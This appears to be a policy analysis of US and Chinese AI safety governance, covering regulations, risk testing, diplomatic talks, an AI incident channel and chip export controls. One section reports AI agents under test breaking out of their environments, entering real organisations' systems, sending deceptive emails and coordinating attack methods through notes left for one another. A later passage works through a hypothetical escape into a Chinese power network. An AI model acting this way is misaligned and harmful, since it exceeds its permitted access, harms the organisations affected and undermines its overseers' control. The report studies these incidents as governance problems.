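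Chinese officials address loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate text with no legal force. In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 wrote that a future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, it added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first, and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website connected the principle with threats to human survival.

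The second version also brings back a danger that TC260 had dropped from its draft standard on chatbots. The committee warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because models absorb it in training. It also recognised that open-source models can be misused, an awkward subject for China, whose leading laboratories release open-weight models and whose leaders promote open innovation. Chinese developers argue that defenders can inspect and adapt such models, but attackers can do the same, and the developer cannot recall a copy after someone downloads it.

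In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks.

Two months earlier, China's central regulators had restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in state-owned firms and government agencies after it spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. They cited data security, and China's computer emergency team also warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete a user's emails or important business data. Officials did not restrict it for everyone, but they limited a useful product partly because it might act against its users' wishes, which is better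 evidence of concern about control than a statement in a framework.

### Emergency plans and a promised law

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, included AI security incidents in the National Emergency Response Plan, which lists them with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things that require "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously. It may be, but the listing does not specify who would shut down a dangerous model or how.

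In September 2025, TC260 tried to fill in some of the detail with emergency guidelines. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases China uses for natural disasters: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review the incident afterwards. These too are only guidelines, and they cover responding to incidents more than testing for dangerous abilities beforehand.

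On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The State Council had put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official still spoke of speeding up *research* into legislation. The November announcement is therefore a reason to expect a law sooner, but it gives little indication of whether that law will require tests for catastrophic risks.

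| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binds developers | California's Senate Bill 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Interim Measures of 2023; Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 to mention AI risk |
| Directs government bodies | June 2026 order and memorandum | National Emergency Response Plan |
| Voluntary or advisory | August testing scheme; September accord | AI Safety Governance Framework; emergency guidelines; company pledges |
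| Still to come | Possible laws based on the accord | Faster AI legislation and lifecycle safety standards |

### What the tests measure

Chinese researchers have tested AI models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, though the law does not require it. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI proposed a framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses a "red line", its developer may have to withhold it or stop work on it.

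The laboratory then applied the scheme to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). The tests covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that models had also reached it for biological and chemical risks. Nine months later, Anthropic withheld a model because it was too good at hacking, so the 2025 results cover an outdated generation of models.

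CAICT, the think tank whose earlier tests grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling, published a more relevant study in November 2025. It evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. CAICT was partly concerned with how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. This is closer to the American approach of measuring how much a model helps a novice.

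The two countries' testing methods have converged more than their rules. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question sets that American researchers helped build. If a Chinese and an American laboratory gave the same model these questions, they could compare the scores directly, but they could still disagree about what score should block a release.

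### What companies publish

A frontier safety policy commits a developer to test for particular dangerous abilities and to take set steps if a result crosses a danger threshold defined in advance. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one.

The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety policies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, none of them had done so. Eight of the twenty companies that made the promise had failed to keep it, including several Western ones. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not disclose the results.

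Chinese companies have instead signed general pledges. In July 2025 they updated their December 2024 pledge, and five more companies joined. Under the new text, signatories agree to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which could include weapons. The pledge sets no threshold, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had broken it.

American policies are more detailed and usually come with published test results, but companies can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it doubted that one company pausing alone would help. An official at METR, an American group that evaluates models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise so gradually that nobody would react. Outsiders can at least see when a company weakens a published policy, but they might not notice if a Chinese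 laboratory abandoned an unpublished one.

### Two attempts to limit hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. No federal rule required this. The June executive order follows a similar pattern, with early access for "trusted partners".

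The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on the model's hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump supports Anthropic's stated reason for caution. Anthropic did not restrict models of this class for long. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

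Moonshot AI could not copy this approach for a model it intended to give away, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. So before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). That was still far above its predecessor's score of 33 per cent.

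Moonshot deliberately made its model worse at something customers might want, and it published the figures. Few Chinese developers had done either, but Moonshot's example shows that not all Chinese companies are silent on dangerous abilities. The effect was small, however. The model lost 9.5 points and still scored 48 points higher than Moonshot's previous one. Moonshot made the weights public in early November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the missing material back in.

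Anthropic limited who could use its model's dangerous hacking ability, while Moonshot reduced the ability itself. Anthropic's method gives more protection as long as the model stays closed and nobody steals it, but some of Moonshot's protection remains after release. Both companies gave something up because of a danger that both governments have named, so hacking is the clearest case in which the two countries' conduct has converged.

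### Models that got out during tests

In 2026 several developers found that models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reported the account that OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. They traced the attack back to early May, when agents struggling with test assignments began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a sort of message board, where the agents shared work and partial methods of attack.

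Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, when American safeguards hindered its work. The case supports the Chinese argument that open models help defenders, but it does not show that they help defenders more than they help criminals.

The other cases varied in cause and severity:

| Who ran the test | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator, the SEC. An outside laboratory, Transluce, discovered it. Another agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. |
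| Anthropic | Its models broke into real systems in four incidents. Staff had told them they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. |
| Irregular, for Meta | A similar error gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and it broke into another company's service and made changes. |
| Google | Gemini models entered the systems of three companies. |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails. The testers had given them internet access on purpose and turned off some safeguards. |
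| Britain's AI Security Institute | Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of its test environment in August. |

Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. OpenAI was slower to tell those affected. According to Görgen, it learned of the Australian intrusion in August and informed the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Employees had warned OpenAI's management about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and managers answered that testing had to keep to the release schedule.

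Almost all of the models in the table are American, but this is weak evidence that Chinese models behave better. American companies disclosed several of the incidents, and outside researchers found others. Chinese rules require companies to report security incidents to the authorities, who do not have to tell the public. The one Chinese model in the table evaded its limits in a foreign laboratory, much as American models did.

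### The gap before release

Several of these incidents involved models that no customer could yet use. China's registration rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, and testers in the American scheme ask for models that are nearly ready to launch. Neither system would necessarily have caught OpenAI's agents in May, when they were still working inside the company.

Both countries began to address this gap in 2026. The September accord covers controls during training, and under the Chinese guidelines for agents, developers should detect and stop improper behaviour. The American companies have promised to hire auditors, and Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Amodei also wants independent monitors placed inside companies, which China has not proposed. Neither government checks that laboratories can contain their own agents.

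There is less conduct to compare for dangers other than hacking. Chinese and American researchers test whether models can help with biological weapons or replicate themselves, but neither country's national law makes release depend on the results. OpenAI may have gone further on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. He said confident safety cases were needed but did not specify the danger, so it is unclear whether the company feared misuse, another escape, or something else.

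## What the negotiations have produced

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and little came of them. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American delegation together with a State Department official. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by someone who has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries.

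Some Americans complained afterwards that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not engage seriously with the risks of frontier models. This is only the American account, and diplomats were a sensible choice if Chinese officials thought the restrictions were the main problem. A few months later, the United States convened a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

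The two governments made more progress on a narrower subject. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, but the commitment covered a specific decision, and both governments published it. Donald Trump took office two months later. For more than a year his administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, and its negotiations with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

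### The Beijing summit of May 2026

On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told the press that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by nonstate actors using open-source tools. Asked about this by a journalist on 7 May, China's foreign ministry said it had no information.

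During the summit, on 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), and said they could talk because "we are in the lead". Beijing formally announced a dialogue five days later. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, but he did not mention a protocol. A protocol would give officials agreed procedures to follow, whereas a dialogue only requires them to meet. In September the White House also used the word "dialogue".

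### Did Mythos restart the talks?

Geopolitechs suggests that the American change of mind may have come from Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April because of its hacking ability. Mythos might be used to automate parts of a cyberattack, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that Chinese developers might be only six to twelve months behind it. Governments have often negotiated over a dangerous technology only after a shock, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents.

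That estimate gave Washington two reasons to talk, both of them problems it could not solve without Beijing. First, if American laboratories had to submit such models for review before release and Chinese laboratories did not, the review would use up part of the American lead. Second, if American companies restricted access to their models while a Chinese company released an equally capable one to everyone, criminals could use the Chinese model.

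The timing and the early emphasis on nonstate actors both fit this explanation. But Trump's visit would probably have produced some announcement about technology anyway. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that the two leaders had faced months of expectations about deals. The explanation also covers only the American side, since Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

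In July, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). The partnerships cannot explain an agreement that Trump and Xi had made two months earlier. The broader suspicion that Washington is afraid of losing is harder to dismiss, and it contradicts Bessent's claim that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. An official who believes this will see an American offer of safety talks as a sign of weakness or an attempt to slow China down.

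Mythos probably explains why the Americans put hacking and nonstate actors near the top of their agenda, and perhaps why they acted in April, but it is a weaker explanation of why the talks exist.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

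Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. Leaving them out made an agreement easier, but the American side had chosen which AI dispute to exclude. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they covered AI. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), did not mention the proposal for alerts.

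Two days earlier CNN had published a story that made such alerts seem more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), an essay by Wang Zhiyuan (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells the story. During the spring's conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst in the American special forces command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship, but a senior analyst then reread the report and found it had no basis. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

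Wang suggests, based on the dates, that the near miss led to the incident channel, but neither government has linked the two. Stanciuc cites an earlier Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and misuse of agents, so they had an agenda before CNN's story appeared. Nothing in the public record shows that the near miss prompted their proposal, though American officials could have known about the ship for months.

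### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House summit between Xi and Trump on 24 September ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

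Late that night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing followed on 26 September with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the English wording of each:

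| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
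| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording. The phrase "next exchange" implies that both governments count an earlier meeting, presumably the one in New York, as part of the dialogue. Neither government promised to do more in the dialogue than exchange views.

The two governments soon disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). When a journalist asked Guo on 28 September whether talks between two countries were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according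 to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has a diplomatic reason to insist on this, because it presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and some analysts think a private arrangement with Washington would make that harder.

Beijing also ties the AI dialogue to its overall relationship with Washington. In May, the White House had described that relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity", in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Guo called the AI dialogue integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect covers each country's political system, territorial integrity and "core interests", in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). For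 Beijing, those interests include Taiwan. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A similar dispute could stop the AI talks even if both governments still feared the same accidents.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" binds only American agencies, but the White House announced that Beijing had also agreed to the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

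Chinese officials did not adopt the term. Beijing's English text uses "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the agreement, uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Guo, Wang Yi and Xi also used "AI". Xi may have agreed privately that Americans could call the technology what they liked, or Trump's staff may have mistaken a polite reply for consent.

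The two labels cover the same technology, but the American one could be misread. An official who takes "SI incident" in its usual technical sense might think the channel is only for machines far beyond human ability, and so fail to report a moderately capable agent that has broken into a hospital's computer systems.

### What an incident channel needs

A direct line between the US and China is useful only if people at both ends know when to use it and what to do with a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed what the public still did not know in mid-November. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

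| Requirement | Why it matters | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Without one, officials may report trivial faults or keep quiet about grave ones | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, without a definition |
| Staff | Someone must receive a message at any hour, understand it and reach a decision maker | Nothing |
| Duty to reply | A sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the other side is checking or preparing to retaliate | Nothing |
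| Follow-up | Both sides need evidence that the system has stopped and that the first account was true | Nothing |

The threshold is also a political problem. According to Wang Zhiyuan, the governments have not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing does not want Washington to define the term alone. He adds that China has not clearly said who would run its end of the line. With a fixed list of events, officials could send a warning without first deciding how dangerous an event was. The list could include any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's power, water or hospital systems.

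Some of the missing details may exist but be unpublished. Governments rarely publish the telephone numbers of duty officers, and keeping staff details secret would do little harm. Secrecy about the threshold is more harmful, because the laboratories have to know what to report to their own governments.

### A hypothetical escape

Suppose an American laboratory is testing a group of unreleased AI agents. Some of them get past the limits of the test, enter a Chinese electricity company's network, and begin copying passwords. The power stays on, but to Chinese engineers the traffic looks like an attack from the United States.

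1. **The laboratory has to notice.** This could take a while, as the run-up to the attack on Hugging Face showed.
2. **It has to tell its government.** OpenAI did not tell Canberra about the intrusion into Australia's health portal until the month after it found out. California's 24-hour rule applies only where lives are in imminent danger or serious injury is likely, and while the power is on, the company's lawyers might argue that neither is the case.
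3. **American officials have to decide whether to warn Beijing.** A warning would admit that an American system had entered Chinese infrastructure. It might also reveal how the agents got in, which the intelligence agencies could want to keep secret.
4. **Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe it.** A real American cyber operation could use the same story as cover. To be convincing, the message would need details that the Chinese could check at once, such as the addresses the agents were using, when they entered, and how to block them.
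5. **Beijing has to answer.** Even a short reply that engineers had received the details and were checking them would tell Washington that nobody was about to retaliate.
6. **Both sides have to confirm that it is over.** The laboratory would show that it had shut down the agents, and the electricity company would look for copies or stolen passwords left behind.

The channel could prevent a crisis if the whole process took an hour. But if the laboratory needed three weeks for the first two steps, the Chinese would almost certainly have found the intruders themselves by then and drawn their own conclusions. The result therefore depends at least as much on domestic monitoring and reporting rules as on the channel itself.

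The example becomes harder if the Chinese notice first. EconoTimes describes a line on which a government reports a serious incident involving *its own* models. But the electricity company's engineers would want to ask, "Are these agents yours?", and it is not clear that the channel allows questions or obliges anyone to answer them.

Open-weight models also make it hard for either government to say which country is responsible for an incident. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American port, the Chinese developer might know nothing about it, and the Chinese government might refuse to accept responsibility for a file that anyone can copy. Yet misuse by nonstate actors was one of the main American reasons for the talks.

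The channel would also suit the cargo ship case badly. The AI system gave American officers a false reason to act but attacked nothing itself, and by the time they knew the reason was false, they had called off the operation. Warning Beijing while the aircraft were in the air would have required the American military to doubt its own intelligence. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. A military line might suit such a case better, but officials would need to know beforehand which line to use.

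### Bessent's November speech

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that he expected the two sides to use the next round to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, saying their interests and approaches would not always coincide.

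His agenda was more specific than anything in the September texts. But it was an American agenda, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary included neither item. It was also hard to reconcile with Washington's secrecy about its own tests, because American officials would be unlikely to give Beijing methods that they keep from smaller American laboratories.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two countries start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even this. In unofficial meetings, according to Geopolitechs, American experts have named testing by simulated attack, biosecurity assessments and limits on what AI agents may do as realistic starting points. Some also proposed that both countries build an emergency shutdown switch into frontier systems.

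Chinese experts worry about how far such cooperation would go, because testers may need a model's weights, code and training data to evaluate it thoroughly. Joint testing could then become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Testers who see only a model's answers learn less and cannot be sure that the laboratory has shown them the real product. If the two countries exchanged test questions and each ran them at home, they would avoid the intelligence risk, but neither could be sure that the other had tested the real product.

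### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips for China. The meeting was friendly, with hand-holding and a brief hug, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that he and Xi had not discussed the definition of "minimum".

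The next day Bessent announced a more definite result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. According to Reuters' account of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, he described the agreement in three ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

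These would be very different commitments. The first would require a person to take part whenever an AI system helped to aim an air-defence gun, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave the choice of each target to machines. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. In the case of the cargo ship, people were involved at every stage and still nearly boarded the ship because they believed the chatbot's report. A person prevented the mistake, but only after checking the evidence, so a useful rule would have to require that check as well as human approval.

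The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. Xinhua reported Xi's usual appeal for human control of AI but mentioned no agreement on military decisions. The omission is significant because Xinhua did report that the two sides decided at the same meeting to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Xi may have agreed in the meeting but preferred not to publish a commitment that binds the Chinese armed forces. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's usual sentence about human control into something more specific. The public record does not show which. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is stronger evidence of a shared position because both governments published it.

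### The missing November exchange

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Xinhua's readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and Bessent's reported remarks on 20 November do not describe a meeting of AI officials. The two presidents did discuss AI, so both governments could say that they had kept their promise. It is unclear whether specialists also met, which matters because presidents are unlikely to define the threshold for an alert themselves.

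### Who sits at the table

In Geneva, the US sent technology specialists and complained that China had sent diplomats. In 2026 both governments gave the subject of AI to their tariff negotiators, Treasury Secretary Bessent and He Lifeng, who is responsible for Chinese economic policy. Both can reach their presidents quickly, which was harder for the officials in Geneva. It also helps that Trump's June order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, which gives the department some part in defending against AI-assisted hacking.

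But neither man's department tests frontier models. In the United States, that work belongs mainly to the National Security Agency and a centre in the Commerce Department. In China, the internet regulator, a standards committee and the Ministry of State Security each deal with part of AI risk, and none closely matches an American body. If an American evaluator asked to meet a Chinese counterpart, Beijing might send a regulator who knows about chatbot content, an engineer from a state laboratory or an intelligence officer, and each would have a different idea of the meeting's purpose.

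This arrangement suits military AI least. The US Treasury Secretary announced the agreement on military decisions, and public accounts mention no commander from either country who has accepted it.

Negotiating AI and trade together also lets a dispute over one affect the other. Bessent is now the main American advocate of a channel that depends on Chinese officials believing him, but he has also threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. Chinese negotiators could hold back on AI to seek concessions on tariffs or chips. So far the link has not stopped the talks, which continued after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September.

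### Talking about speed

Amodei has suggested that Washington and Beijing might one day agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. Neither government's September text mentions the pace of development. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks this would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Beijing dismissed the American executives' warnings as fear-mongering.

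Trump's objection is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against discussing a slowdown with China, since only a mutual arrangement would address it. Officials could begin well short of a limit, by comparing which test results would lead each country to hold back a model, or by telling each other when a laboratory had stopped a training run because of a danger. A limit would require each government to know what the other's laboratories were training, and Chinese experts already regard much less intrusive inspection as a risk.

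Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, and neither government has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result on AI would probably come from the two leaders' meeting. The two governments have not yet said what the "minimum" guardrails are or who will respond when the incident channel is used.

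## What each side does against the other

In 2026 Washington twice closed gaps in its chip controls, threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions, and ordered its civilian agencies to stop using one company's models. Chinese ministries protested each time, and Chinese authorities and companies limited the use of American chips and models at home. Each side gave security reasons for nearly every measure, but few of the measures dealt with the dangers the two governments had agreed to discuss, such as criminals with capable models.

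### Chips sold to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to China since October 2022. The controls have expanded "in fits and starts", according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

On 15 January, BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but no longer the newest. It had presumed that it would refuse export applications, but began considering them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds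 that the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, to keep out blacklisted companies and foreign militaries.

The supply condition protects American customers, and the vetting is meant to keep the chips from the Chinese armed forces. Neither condition covers what a civilian laboratory trains on the chips, so a Chinese company could meet both and still develop a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

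On 31 May, about two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an AI dialogue, BIS issued guidance closing a gap in chip export controls that the administration itself had created. In May 2025 the administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden government's worldwide licensing system for chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance confirmed that a November 2023 licence requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

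BIS called the guidance a clarification of existing rules. China's Ministry of Commerce said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). An American official could sincerely think the rules had not changed, while a Chinese company that had been buying through the gap would experience the guidance as a new restriction.

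### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips by renting time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre and sending its work over the internet, so no chip enters China. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to limit this. Its stated purpose was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

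As Morrison Foerster explain, the rule has three main parts for chip buyers:

- Sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027.
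- Sellers need a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States can be exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. A data centre that rented 800 of them to Chinese companies would cross it even if the chips were split between two linked buildings, because BIS counts linked sites together.

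This threshold is low for frontier AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have about the same score, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for research and modest services, but they would need a licence for any large training run.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for the weights of advanced AI models. This changes little in practice because BIS had not been enforcing the old rule. But a terrorist group or foreign laboratory would need the weights of a dangerous closed model to run it. BIS removed the category while tightening access to chips, prioritizing limits on Chinese companies' computing power.

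BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Chinese officials have to discuss incident warnings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the rule they most object to.

The timing of the BIS rule on remote access may owe more to a domestic scandal than to the Shenzhen summit. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting late against the company. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Before BIS issued the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing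 Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. If Lutnick did delay them, the administration held back a control for the sake of the relationship until three days before the leaders met.

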